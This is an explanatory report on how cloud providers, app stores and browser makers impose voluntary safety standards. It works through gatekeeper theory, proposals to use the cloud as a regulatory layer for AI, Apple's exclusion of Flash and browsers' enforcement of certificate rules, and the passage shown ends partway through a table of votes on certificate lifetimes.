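# Voluntary AI safety standards at cloud providers and app stores

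## What a gatekeeper is and how it can impose a standard

App stores and cloud computing companies stand between many AI systems and the people who use them. A phone user gets a chatbot from Apple's App Store or Google Play. A bank can rent a language model through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose clouds supply computing power and software over the internet. These companies write rules about what they will carry, some of which concern safety, such as a ban on certain images or an identity check on customers. A rule on safety, security or process is a voluntary standard if no law obliges the company to adopt or enforce it. The standard is voluntary only for the company that adopts it, because a developer who cannot sell without the store has to comply even if no law requires it.

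A company in this position is a gatekeeper because others must pass through it to reach users or computing power, and it can refuse them. Lawyers have worked with the idea for forty years. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people, such as the accountants and lawyers of fraudulent clients, liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have prevented. In his sense, a gatekeeper is someone who can disrupt misconduct by withholding cooperation. For example, a fraudulent share sale that needs an auditor's signature fails if no auditor will sign.

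Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions by which Kraakman judged whether the law should compel gatekeepers to act:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. The gatekeepers' own incentives to stop it are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers they could turn to.
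4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

He also counted the cost to innocent third parties, such as the honest client whose accountant now treats her with suspicion.

Kraakman was writing about compulsory gatekeeping. A voluntary standard reverses his second condition, because the company acts only if its own incentives are strong enough. The other conditions apply with little change. The third is the hardest to meet, because it fails as soon as a refused developer can find another store or host. All the conditions together are difficult to satisfy, even for compulsory schemes. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper liability has to cost less than direct penalties, and that nobody can easily establish the many conditions this depends on.

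### From the chip to the phone

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes the AI industry as a stack of four layers: specialised chips, the cloud data centres that house them, the models that developers train and run there, and the applications that use the models. Model catalogues and app stores also sit between models and their users. A model catalogue is a cloud company's list of AI models, its own and other firms', that customers can use through its service. Amazon's is Bedrock, and Google offers one through Vertex AI.

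Gatekeepers can refuse at every stage. A chip maker can decline to sell. A cloud company can decline to rent out servers, or end the contract of a customer who breaks its acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the service. It can also leave a model out of its catalogue, or list the model and add controls. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that these controls come on top of any the model's maker already applies, and the cloud company can act on every request that passes through the catalogue. One of the paper's examples is a Google classifier that checks for child sexual abuse material in the images customers send to other firms' models. Finally, an app store can reject the finished app.

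Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes these sites as another point of control, but an awkward one to run because a model can both contain objectionable content and serve as an open-ended tool. Other products can avoid a gatekeeper, since a chatbot on a website needs no app store and a company with its own data centre needs no cloud provider. Anyone who has already saved a model's weights can run them without further permission. All of these give a refused party an exit, meaning a move to another store, host or channel that does not apply the rule.

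A gatekeeper's refusal hurts more when there are fewer alternatives, and the chip layer has the fewest. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computation, and Taiwan accounts for 92% of leading-edge chip fabrication. The paper also measures concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a pure monopoly. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, scores 8,100, while cloud infrastructure scores 1,410. But chip makers know little about what buyers later run on their chips, so they are the gatekeepers least able to see misuse.

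A company's place in the supply of models also doesn't determine how much control it has over users. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) ranks companies by who supplies whom, using public data that it describes as incomplete. Apple appears downstream in the ranking for models, among the buyers, but it is the last gatekeeper before an app reaches an iPhone owner.

Cloud market share figures usually come from Synergy Research Group. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 26%, 19% and 16% of a $168 billion market in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined share was 61%, compared with 63% in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). For phones, Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone OS Market Share* tracks sales by operating system in individual countries, and the technology site NoypiGeeks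 reports Counterpoint's worldwide figures.

| Market | Shares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure, world, Q3 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Alibaba 4%, Oracle 4%, SpaceX/xAI 3%, Anthropic 2%, CoreWeave 2% | Haranas |
| Smartphone sales, world, Q2 2026 | Android 73%, iOS 20%, HarmonyOS 5% | NoypiGeeks |
| Smartphone sales, United States, Q2 2026 | iOS 51%, Android 49% | Counterpoint Research |
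| Smartphone sales, China, Q2 2026 | Android 58%, HarmonyOS 24%, iOS 18% | Counterpoint Research |
| Smartphone sales, India, Q2 2026 | Android 91%, iOS 9% | Counterpoint Research |

These cloud and phone shares are only rough measures of control over AI hosting and app distribution. The cloud shares cover all rented infrastructure, and AI services make up only about a third of it, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), so a company's share of AI hosting may differ a good deal from its share of the whole. The phone figures count new handsets, but the iPhone's share is higher among phones in use. iOS accounts for 31.3% of mobile traffic worldwide and Android for 68.5%, according to data from the web-traffic firm StatCounter cited by MobiLoud (2026). An operating system's share can also differ from its app store's share, because Android has long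 allowed alternative distribution, the installation of apps from outside the phone maker's own store. In most countries, Google therefore has less control over an Android phone than Apple has over an iPhone.

### Admission, defaults, ranking, removal

The simplest way for a gatekeeper to impose a standard is an admission condition, a requirement that a product must meet before the gatekeeper will distribute or host it. The condition applies before the product has any users on that service, when a refusal does the gatekeeper the least harm. Removal, which means withdrawing a product or customer the gatekeeper has already admitted, does more harm because users lose something they rely on and the gatekeeper loses revenue it was already earning. Removal is also limited in its effect, since a hosting site that deletes a model cannot delete the copies people have made.

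Default settings are a gentler way to impose a standard. If a model catalogue turns on a content filter by default, customers can turn it off, but many will never look for the setting. Ranking affects which apps users notice, and an app that never appears in search results is nearly as invisible to them as one the store rejected. Because ranking produces no refusal letter, outsiders find it hard to tell what a gatekeeper is using it for. In a 2026 essay, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that Google and Amazon first built search results around what suited the searcher and later replaced them with inferior paid results, while neither regulators nor the public could see the operating figures behind the change. Outsiders would find it just as hard to check a ranking that favours safer apps.

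The levers require different amounts of knowledge. Kraakman distinguished three kinds of gatekeeper: whistleblowers, who alert the authorities; bouncers, who turn away people who fail a simple test; and chaperones, who watch and steer a client over a long relationship. An app store that reviews submissions is mostly a bouncer. A cloud company that runs a model on its own servers, and can act on each request, is closer to a chaperone, and it pays for the extra supervision.

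### Kinds of rule, and degrees of choice

The kind of standard a gatekeeper imposes matters as much as how it enforces it. A technical standard requires the product to have a certain property, such as encrypted connections, and software can often test for it in seconds. A process standard requires the developer to do something, such as run a set of safety tests before release or keep an address for reports of security flaws. The gatekeeper mostly sees paperwork about the process and has to trust it. A content rule governs what the product may show or produce, and somebody has to judge the cases. Zittrain notes that an operator of an early online bulletin board who wanted to police defamation would have had to know what users were posting and work out whether it was true. The same enforcement tool can serve more than one kind of rule. Software can test for technical properties, for example,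 but it can also help enforce a content rule, as Google's image classifier does.

"Voluntary" also covers a wide range. At one end, a company adopts a rule that nobody has asked for, because it prefers its service that way. Signed commitments to a code of practice are further along, followed by rules that a company adopts because customers or newspapers demand them. At the far end, the company chooses while a legislature or regulator threatens it with a draft law. The law may require nothing yet in any of these cases, but it would be odd to call the last choice free. Obligation falls outside this range, and *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes it for compute providers in four roles, including securing systems and keeping records.

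Courts can also influence a gatekeeper's choice without ordering anything. In 1991 an American court held that the online service CompuServe was a passive distributor of its users' material and so not liable for a defamatory newsletter that it had no reason to know about. Its rival Prodigy advertised itself as family-friendly and screened what its users posted. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher, with heavier responsibility, because of that screening. As Zittrain recounts, the court accepted that Prodigy might now want to become more passive. A company that had voluntarily adopted a standard was worse off in law than one that had not, until Congress overrode the ruling with a statute in 1996.

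### A simple decision rule

The Prodigy court reasoned that whether to filter depended on whether the public wanted filtering enough for the extra revenue to cover the cost of insuring against mistakes. In a fuller version of this calculation, a gatekeeper would adopt a standard when the liability, reputational damage and regulation it avoids, plus any commercial gain, outweigh the cost of enforcement, the lost revenue and the loss of app and model developers to rivals.

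This is a simplification, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose a cloud company earns $50 million a year from hosting one developer's models and is considering requiring a safety test for admission. The test would cost $5 million a year to run and would remove a 2% annual chance of a disaster that costs the company $1 billion, an expected saving of $20 million a year. If no other cloud requires the test, the developer has, say, an 80% chance of leaving rather than complying. The company then expects to lose $40 million in revenue and spend $5 million on testing, a total of $45 million, so it does not adopt the standard. If the other two large clouds require the same test and the chance of leaving drops to 20%, the expected loss falls to $15 million, which is less than the saving, so the company adopts it. The models are just as dangerous as before, but the developer is less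 able to avoid the test by moving to another cloud, which is the subject of Kraakman's third condition.

Leaving a cloud provider is harder than a list of rivals suggests. Ramzanali notes that customers face fees for moving their data out and that large datasets take a long time to transfer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that developers get locked in when a model provider bundles its models with tools and deployment systems. But the choice of hosts is growing. According to TelecomTV, the fastest-growing second-tier providers were Oracle and "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave and Nebius, newer companies that have grown with the demand for AI computing.

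The rule has gaps that matter in real cases. It counts harm to the public only when that harm leads to a lawsuit, scandal or law that affects the company. It assumes that imposing a standard reduces each of the costs it lists, but Prodigy shows that doing so can increase liability. "Commercial gain" can also include the benefit of hindering a competitor. Ramzanali notes that the parents of the three big clouds are suppliers, customers, competitors and investors of the firms they host, so they may profit from a safety requirement that a rival's model fails, even if it makes no one safer. Outsiders cannot quantify most of the rule's terms, so it is more useful for classifying a company's reasons than for predicting its decisions.

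### The cloud as a regulatory layer

The economist Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly together run a research effort called the AI Disclosures Project. In April 2025, in *Cloud Infrastructure as a Regulatory Layer for AI?*, they proposed that the cloud could serve as a foundational regulatory layer for AI, "enforcing agreed upon standards and operational controls". This is one of the most far-reaching arguments for gatekeepers, though they offered it as a hypothesis to debate and "ultimately reject if need be".

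Strauss and O'Reilly argue mainly that the company whose servers run a finished AI product can notice risks that a check of the model alone would miss. Their slides attribute about 15% of an AI product's risk to the model and 85% to the system around it. They give no source for the split, which is best read as a rough guess, but if it is even roughly right, a regulator who inspects only models misses most of the risk. Cloud companies already act on child abuse material, as the law requires, and on breaches of their own terms. Strauss and O'Reilly suggested building on this with more automated moderation, know-your-customer checks (verifying who a customer is before or while serving them), automated scoring of new customers' code, and minimum safeguards for models on Amazon's Bedrock. Their precedent was Visa and Mastercard, whose rules are specific enough to set conditions for showing sex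 with vampires, and which have become what the slides call "de facto regulators" of online pornography.

Strauss and O'Reilly also raise doubts, mostly on slides that come after the one marked "End". When Visa and Mastercard enforced sanctions against Russia, they gave people a reason to look for other ways to pay, and a cloud that polices its customers may also give them a reason to look elsewhere. Privacy is another difficulty, because companies move to the cloud on the understanding that the host does not read what they keep there. Strauss and O'Reilly wondered whether automated filters could do the monitoring without exposing customers' data. They also cite Amazon's "shared responsibility" model, under which Amazon is responsible for the security of the cloud itself and customers for the security of what they put in it. A host that judged what its customers run would be crossing that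 line. A cloud company can see much more of what customers do in a model catalogue, where requests pass through its own service, than on servers that customers rent and fill with their own software.

Strauss and O'Reilly left open the question of "whose standards", but their later work leans against letting the cloud companies decide. Four months after the presentation, *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) argued for open protocols, which are shared technical rules that anyone can use, over closed standards that would let a few gatekeepers dictate terms to everyone else. In his 2026 essay, O'Reilly still holds that regulators should work from the points where they can observe AI in use, but he says those points are "still emerging".

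## Apple's refusal of Flash, 2007 to 2020

When Apple released the iPhone in 2007, its browser could not run Flash, Adobe's software for playing video, animation and games on web pages. Adobe stopped distributing Flash at the end of 2020. By then browsers could do most of the same things with HTML5, an open standard for web pages that lets browsers play video without extra software. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss contrast open protocols with the terms that gatekeepers dictate, but in this case Apple, a gatekeeper, supported the open standard. It is hard to tell whether Apple's refusal caused HTML5 to replace Flash, because Flash also had serious faults.

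### What depended on Flash

Browsers in the mid-2000s needed a plug-in, an extra program that the user installed, to play video. Apple, Microsoft and RealNetworks competed for this market. CNNMoney's *How YouTube made Flash king of Web video* (2006) traces Flash's success to a developer who worked out how to embed video in Flash as a series of images. Macromedia, which owned Flash before Adobe bought the company, then improved the playback. Flash video also played inside the web page, which helped Flash against its rivals.

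By November 2006, Adobe claimed that Flash Player was on over 700 million computers and mobile devices. Three years later, Adobe's *Flash Player penetration* reported that it was on 99% of internet-connected desktops in mature markets such as the United States and Japan, compared with 65% for Apple's QuickTime. Alphr's *99% Flash Player Penetration* (2009) had objected to an earlier version of this estimate because Adobe took the total number of PCs from a two-year-old forecast, but the error would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that most of these desktops had Flash Player.

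The figures for Flash video also come from Adobe, whose officials claimed in eWeek's *Adobe AIR, Flash Installations Surge* that people watched more than 80% of online videos worldwide with Flash. By 2010 the company was saying that 75% of the web's video was in Flash. Watching video online was already common when the iPhone appeared. According to Pew Research Center's *Online video proliferates as viewers share what they find online* (2007), 57% of American adults who used the internet had watched or downloaded online video, and 19% did so on a typical day. The loss of games is harder to quantify, but Apple never disputed that iPhone owners could not play Flash games.

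The gap soon caused Apple some embarrassment. In August 2008 the British advertising regulator upheld complaints about a commercial in which Apple claimed that the iPhone offered all parts of the internet. Apple replied that it had meant the availability of websites and "not every aspect of functionality", according to Fortune's *Apple iPhone ad banned in the U.K* (2008).

### Six reasons, and whose interest they served

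In April 2010 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, defended the refusal in an open letter, "Thoughts on Flash". Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history* reproduces the text, in which Jobs gave six reasons:

1. **Openness.** Adobe alone controlled Flash, whereas a standards committee controlled HTML5.
2. **The "full web".** Almost all Flash video also existed in H.264, a compression format that Apple's devices could play, so their owners missed little.
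3. **Reliability, security and performance.** The security company Symantec had singled out Flash for one of the worst records of 2009. Jobs also called Flash the main reason that Macs crashed, and said Adobe had never managed to show Apple a phone on which it ran well.
4. **Battery life.** An iPhone could play H.264 video for up to 10 hours because a dedicated chip decoded it. Video that software had to decode drained the battery in under 5.
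5. **Touch.** Many Flash sites used menus that open when a mouse pointer hovers over them, and a touch screen has no pointer.
6. **Control of the platform.** Adobe wanted developers to use Flash to build apps for several makes of phone at once. Jobs feared that they would have to wait for Adobe to support each new iPhone feature, and that Adobe might skip any feature that rival phones lacked.

Only the third reason concerns safety, and Jobs's evidence on security was one sentence about Symantec. Battery life and touch concern quality. The battery comparison is also weaker evidence against Flash than it appears, because Jobs was comparing two ways of decoding video. He acknowledged that Flash had recently added support for H.264, so a site could in principle have re-encoded its videos and kept Flash.

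The sixth reason, which Jobs called the most important, is the closest to Apple's commercial interest, because customers have less reason to buy an iPhone if the best apps run equally well on a rival's phone. But users also suffer when apps lag behind the phone they run on. The argument for openness also partly served Apple's interests. Jobs admitted that the iPhone's operating system was proprietary and asked for openness only on the web, where Apple would otherwise have depended on Adobe.

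Adobe said that Apple was protecting its App Store. Jobs denied this, but his answer on games somewhat supports Adobe's claim: he conceded that Flash games would not run and pointed players to the 50,000 games and entertainment titles in Apple's store. Some evidence suggests that the security worry was sincere. Bob Burrough, a former software manager at Apple, has said that the company explored running Flash on the iPhone but that Jobs did not trust Adobe to fix its security problems. Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, rejected the claim that Flash drained batteries and blamed Apple's software for Flash's crashes.

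### The rule against outside tools

Apple kept the Flash plug-in out of the iPhone's browser, but Adobe still had another way onto the phone, because developers could write a program in Flash and convert it into an app. Apple closed this route in April 2010 by changing its developer licence. According to Slashdot's *Apple Relaxes iOS Development Tool Restrictions* (2010), the new terms banned the use of cross-platform compilers, which turn one piece of source code into apps for several kinds of device. This condition for admission concerned how developers made an app, regardless of what the app did, so Apple would reject an app that began as a Flash project even if it behaved identically to an app made another way.

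The European Commission opened a preliminary investigation that spring. The Register (2010) reported that it centred on possible harm to other makers of development tools. *Brussels on the phone* (Padilla, 2010) describes the disputed tools as letting developers use their apps in competitors' products, so rival phone makers also had a stake.

On 9 September, Apple (2010) lifted all its restrictions on development tools, "as long as the resulting apps do not download any code". Sixteen days later the European Commission (2010) welcomed the change and said it intended to close its investigation. The timing suggests that the investigation influenced Apple's decision, but doesn't prove it. Apple credited feedback from developers, and TechRadar's *Why the App Store isn't suddenly a free-for-all* called Apple's reason unclear and doubted that the company had given in to anyone.

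When a regulator took an interest, Apple dropped the more commercial part of the rule, which had mostly kept developers away from tools that also served its rivals. It kept the part that protected its security checks by preventing apps from downloading new code after review and turning into something the reviewers never saw. *App Store Changes* (2010) noted that Flash-based apps could now enter the store, at least in theory. Apple still kept Flash out of the browser, a restriction the Commission had not been investigating.

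### Publishers re-encode their video

A publisher who wanted iPhone viewers had to supply video that the phone could play, which in practice meant H.264. TV Technology's *Web video goes HD* reported that Adobe's Flash player had gained support for the format. A publisher could therefore encode a video once, send it straight to the iPhone's browser and show the same file to desktop visitors through Flash.

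The conversion of web video to H.264 was well under way before Jobs wrote his letter. Encoding.com converted some 5 million videos in 2009 for clients such as MySpace. In the four quarters to spring 2010, H.264 rose from 31% to 66% of its output, while Flash's own formats fell from 69% to 26%. Elmer-DeWitt (2010), in *Apple vs. Adobe*, reported these figures three days after the letter appeared, so the letter cannot explain the change, but Apple's refusal of Flash over the previous three years might. He also reported his readers' objection that some of the H.264 video would have reached viewers through Flash.

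The video search company MeFeedia surveyed 33,000 sources to measure how much web video a browser could play in HTML5. The share rose from 10% in January 2010 to 63% in February 2011, according to MediaPost's *Most Web Video Is HTML5-Ready*. MediaPost attributed the increase to large sites such as YouTube and DailyMotion, so a few companies accounted for much of it. In its October 2010 update, quoted in Aphelis' *Growth of HTML5 video available on the web*, MeFeedia put the share at 54% and said mobile devices were driving the growth. Flash remained the dominant player on desktops, and many publishers had begun to embed video so that they could switch players according to the viewer's device.

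Adobe also adapted. In August 2011 it unveiled Edge, a tool for making Flash-style animation in HTML5 that would run on an iPhone, according to AppleInsider's *Adobe confirms it will no longer develop Flash for mobile browsers*. That November it stopped developing Flash Player for mobile browsers. Developers could still turn Flash projects into phone apps, an Adobe spokeswoman stressed in the Los Angeles Times' *Adobe ending mobile Flash Player, cutting 750 jobs* (2011). Danny Winokur, an Adobe vice president, wrote in a post quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Adobe ditches Flash for Mobile. You win this round Apple* that all major mobile devices now supported HTML5. Adobe also had fairly little revenue to lose. *What the end of Flash means for Adobe* (Frommer, 2011) cites an analyst's estimate that Flash brought in about 7% of the company's sales in fiscal 2009.

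*Adobe ends mobile Flash development* (2011) explains why a decision about phones would also affect desktops. Developers who have to build a version without Flash for phones can use that version everywhere, so a separate Flash version adds to their costs without reaching more people.

### The slower decline on desktops

Websites took years to move away from Flash. In *HTTP Archive*, Souders (2012) tracked 11,910 websites through 2011 and found that the average amount of Flash they sent fell only from 71 to 64 kilobytes, while their total size grew by 21%.

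Two later series measure Flash use in different ways. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of client-side programming languages* gives the share of websites using Flash each January. Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* gives the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a site with Flash on a given day. ITPro's *Adobe Flash is nearly dead, with 95% of websites ditching it* supplies the W3Techs figure for 2011 and a Google figure for 2018.

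| Year | Websites using Flash (W3Techs) | Desktop Chrome users meeting Flash (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 28.5% | |
| 2014 | | 80% |
| 2015 | 12.1% | |
| 2017 | 7.3% | 17% |
| 2018 | 5.5% | under 8% |
| 2020 | 2.8% | |
| 2021 | 2.2% | |

More than half of the websites that used Flash in 2011 had dropped it by January 2015. But most Chrome users still encountered it every day in 2014, probably because heavily visited sites and advertising networks still used it. Business Insider's *Slowly but surely, web sites are abandoning Flash* reports that nearly half of all sites used Flash in 2011, based on data that include advertisements from outside networks.

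The sharp fall in Chrome users' encounters with Flash came while Google was taking its own steps against it. Google moved YouTube to HTML5 in 2015 (TechRadar, *The long and painful death of Flash*). In August 2016 it announced that Chrome would start blocking more than 90% of the web's Flash in September and make HTML5 the default by December (Fortune, 2016). It also planned to stop accepting Flash display advertisements in January 2017. Google was therefore a second company restricting Flash, and on desktops the more important one. It had good security grounds, since eWeek's *Google to Phase Out Flash Player Support in Chrome* counts 314 Flash vulnerabilities disclosed in 2015 alone.

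In July 2017 Adobe announced that it would stop updating and distributing Flash Player at the end of 2020. Adobe's *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* gives two reasons: open standards could now do most of what plug-ins had done, and browser makers were dropping plug-ins. Adobe made the plan with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

### Would Flash have declined without Apple?

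Android phones seem to offer a natural test of whether Apple's refusal caused Flash to fail on phones, because Flash did run on them. If it worked well there and still disappeared, Apple's refusal is the likelier cause. If it worked badly, its own defects may have been the cause. The limited evidence suggests that it worked badly. Jobs wrote that Adobe had promised a smartphone version for early 2009 and then postponed it three times. In 2011, as Cult of Mac recounts, the technology columnist Walt Mossberg told Narayen that Flash was poor on Android too, though this was only one reviewer's opinion. Creative Bloq's *Adobe stops developing Flash for mobile* quotes Adobe's announcement that year that it would no longer adapt the player to new combinations of chip, browser and operating system. The many such combinations among Android phones may have been a further problem, since each could mean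 more work for Adobe.

Android is also an imperfect test because Apple's refusal affected it. MeFeedia found in October 2010 that HTML5-compatible video, mostly H.264, was the most common kind on mobile devices, including Android phones. Its figures don't show whether publishers chose it because Flash ran badly or because they had already made H.264 files for the iPhone and saw no point in a separate Flash service for Android.

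Other companies were moving in the same direction for their own reasons. Video.js' *Over 50% of web users now support HTML5 video* attributes much of the growth in browser support to Chrome, which was taking users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and credits the iPhone with speeding up adoption. Microsoft was also turning away from plug-ins in the touch-oriented "Metro" browsing it planned for Windows. Flash also had security flaws and menus that needed a mouse, so it seems unlikely that it would have lasted on phones even if Apple had allowed it in 2007.

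Flash would probably have lasted longer on phones if Apple had allowed it. On desktops, where Flash faced no comparable refusal until Google's, most Chrome users still encountered it daily in 2014, three years after Adobe stopped developing it for mobile browsers. The comparison is rough because Flash suited a computer with a mouse and mains power far better than a phone, and nobody can say how many years earlier Flash ended because of Apple's decision. The case for Apple's influence is strongest for video on phones between 2007 and 2011, and much weaker for Flash's final disappearance from desktops.

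Conditions also favoured Apple. A replacement format already existed, publishers could convert to it cheaply, and Adobe could not get its plug-in into the iPhone's browser without Apple's consent. Safety seems to have played little part in the publishers' decisions. They re-encoded their video to reach iPhone users, and would have had the same reason to do so if Flash had been secure.

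## Web browsers and the rules for security certificates

Browser makers have enforced security rules on the companies that issue website certificates, using the kind of control that Apple had over Flash. A certificate is a small file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real website. Browser makers have stopped trusting two large issuers, and Google has made issuers publish the certificates they issue. Browser makers have also cut the longest permitted life of a certificate from 825 days in 2019 to 200 in 2026. One of those cuts, which Apple imposed in 2020, closely resembled a proposal that the industry's voting body had rejected a few months earlier.

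### How a browser decides which issuers to trust

A certificate ties a website's name to a cryptographic key, a long number that the site uses to set up encrypted connections. The process has five steps:

1. The owner of a website applies to an issuer, also known as a certificate authority.
2. The issuer checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name, such as example.com.
3. The issuer adds a start date and an expiry date, and signs the certificate with its own key.
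4. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks that the name matches, that the certificate is in date, and that the signature traces back to an issuer on the browser's list of trusted issuers, its root store.
5. If a check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning in place of the site.

Any issuer on the list can vouch for almost any website, so a careless issuer endangers people who visit sites that have never dealt with it. Suppose it gives a certificate for a bank's address to a criminal who can also intercept the bank's traffic. The browser will accept the criminal's copy of the bank's site as real, and customers will enter their passwords over what Tom's Hardware's *Symantec Responds To Google Distrusting Its Certificates* calls an "ostensibly secure connection".

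An issuer's business also depends on being on the list. Issuers can sign whatever they want, as AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* points out, but certificates that browsers don't trust are useless for public websites. A refused issuer's only other option is for organisations to add it by hand to the lists on their own computers, which works for internal networks but not for websites that sell to the public.

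Issuers and browser makers negotiate most of their rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. Its current bylaws divide voting members into two classes, certificate issuers and certificate consumers, and the consumers are mostly browser makers. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by consumers, so either class can block it. The Forum's main product is the Baseline Requirements, which specify, among other things, how an issuer must check who controls a domain and how quickly it must cancel a faulty certificate.

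The Forum cannot enforce these requirements. Its *CA Browser Forum Bylaws v2.5* describes it as a group with no corporate status and "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". The requirements matter because browser makers adopted them as the minimum for a place on their lists, according to *Discussion Period Begins*, a proposal Wilson (2025) made on Apple's behalf. Each browser maker can also add its own conditions.

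### Symantec loses its place, 2015 to 2018

The security company Symantec was one of the largest certificate issuers. It bought its certificate business from VeriSign for $1.28 billion in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. By January 2015 it accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates.

In 2015 Google discovered a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec investigated and reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google's engineers then searched public certificate logs and found several more questionable certificates within minutes. Symantec audited itself again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google was worried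 both by the errors and by Symantec's inability to establish their extent even after an audit. It demanded an outside security audit and required Symantec to log all new certificates publicly from June 2016.

In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla discussion group reported more suspect Symantec certificates. Google said in March that Symantec had first reported 127 of them, but that after further questions the number had grown to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec had also let at least four outside organisations issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision, and had been slow to disclose those organisations' failings. According to SecurityWeek, Symantec replied that only 127 certificates were faulty and that they had "resulted in no consumer harm".

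Symantec may have counted the certificates that someone had shown to be wrong, while Google may have counted all those that relied on checks nobody could vouch for. When Google summarised the case that September, it gave no total and wrote only of "numerous" certificates. The lack of supervision is better evidence against Symantec than either number, because an issuer that doesn't monitor the people using its systems cannot know how many bad certificates they have produced.

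Google could hardly reject all of Symantec's certificates overnight. Data from Mozilla's Firefox browser showed that they accounted for 42% of certificate checks, though Google warned that this figure exaggerated the likely disruption. It first proposed to lower the maximum lifetime of Symantec's certificates, release by release, from 33 months to nine. After four months of public argument it settled on a simpler plan, which Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out for website owners:

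| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | Cut-off for new certificates from Symantec's old systems; Chrome would reject any issued later |
| About 17 April 2018 (Chrome 66) | Chrome rejects Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 |
| About 23 October 2018 (Chrome 70) | Chrome rejects nearly all remaining certificates from the old systems |

Browsers rejected the oldest Symantec certificates first because Symantec had not been required to log all of them. Markham (2017) gives this reason on Mozilla's behalf in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*. Mozilla had wanted to reject these certificates by December 2017, and Google had originally proposed August 2017. Google chose April 2018 to give website owners more time and to avoid the end of the year, when many companies freeze changes to their systems.

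The plan also required an independent company to issue certificates for Symantec while Symantec rebuilt its own systems. Symantec chose DigiCert, a smaller issuer, then decided to sell it the whole business instead of rebuilding. The companies announced the sale on 2 August 2017, six days after Google published its final dates. Fortune's *Symantec Plans to Sell This Business for Nearly $1 Billion* (2017) said the sale would get Symantec out of its feud with Google. Thoma Bravo's *DigiCert Completes Acquisition of Symantec’s Website Security and Related PKI Solutions* (2017) gives the terms as $950 million in cash and about 30% of DigiCert's shares, so it's unclear whether Symantec lost money on its 2010 purchase of the business. Talks must have begun before Google published the final dates, but it is hard to believe that Symantec would have sold on these terms, or at all, if browsers had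 still trusted it.

### Public logs become a condition of trust

The logs that exposed Symantec's errors are part of a system called Certificate Transparency. An issuer submits each certificate to public logs and receives signed timestamps, which it usually embeds in the certificate. Chrome checks for these timestamps when it connects to a site. Logging doesn't prevent an issuer from making a bad certificate, but it makes the certificate hard to hide. Google's *Certificate Transparency* explains that website owners can look for certificates issued in their name without permission, and that anyone, including browser makers, can check whether an issuer is following the rules.

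Google introduced the requirement in stages. From January 2015 it applied to "extended validation" certificates. Issuers of these certificates also check the organisation behind the site, and browsers displayed that organisation's name. In June 2016 Google extended the requirement to Symantec's other certificates. That October it announced that it wanted logging for every new certificate that browsers trust by default.

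Google moved the deadline from October 2017 to April 2018 after a consultation that included a two-day conference with 55 participants (Sleevi, 2017, *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*). It did so partly because other browser makers were building their own support for the logs, and it hoped to arrive at rules that would protect their users too. In its final notice to issuers, Google said Chrome would show a full-page warning for any unlogged certificate issued after 30 April 2018 (O'Brien, 2018, *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*). Private certificates that an organisation uses on its own computers were exempt.

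At least one issuer wanted more scrutiny than Google was offering. About two months before the deadline, Doug Beattie of the issuer GlobalSign wrote in the same thread that some of the company's timestamps were invalid because its software put certain fields in the wrong order. He asked whether Google could publish a list of recent certificates with this kind of fault, so that issuers could fix them before users saw warnings.

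### The dispute over lifetimes

A certificate records what was true when the issuer checked it. The domain may later change owners, or someone may steal the private key. The issuer can then revoke the certificate, but browser makers have long argued that revocation checks are too slow, intrusive or unreliable to protect everyone. Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage even if revocation fails.

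In 2019 a certificate could last up to 825 days. An issuer could also reuse its check of a domain for 825 days and issue a new certificate on the last day. A mistaken check could therefore do harm for 1,650 days, about four and a half years. Sleevi proposed in the Forum to cut both periods to about a year, with the support of Apple and the issuer Let's Encrypt. Helme reports in *Ballot SC22* that an earlier proposal had divided the browser makers, with two in favor, two against and Apple abstaining, and that almost every issuer had opposed it.

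This time the browser makers were unanimous, but the issuers were not persuaded. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records the result, and Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*, gives the result of a later vote on much shorter lifetimes:

| Proposal | Issuers | Browser makers and other certificate consumers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: about one year | 11 yes, 20 no, 2 abstentions | 7 yes, 0 no | Failed |
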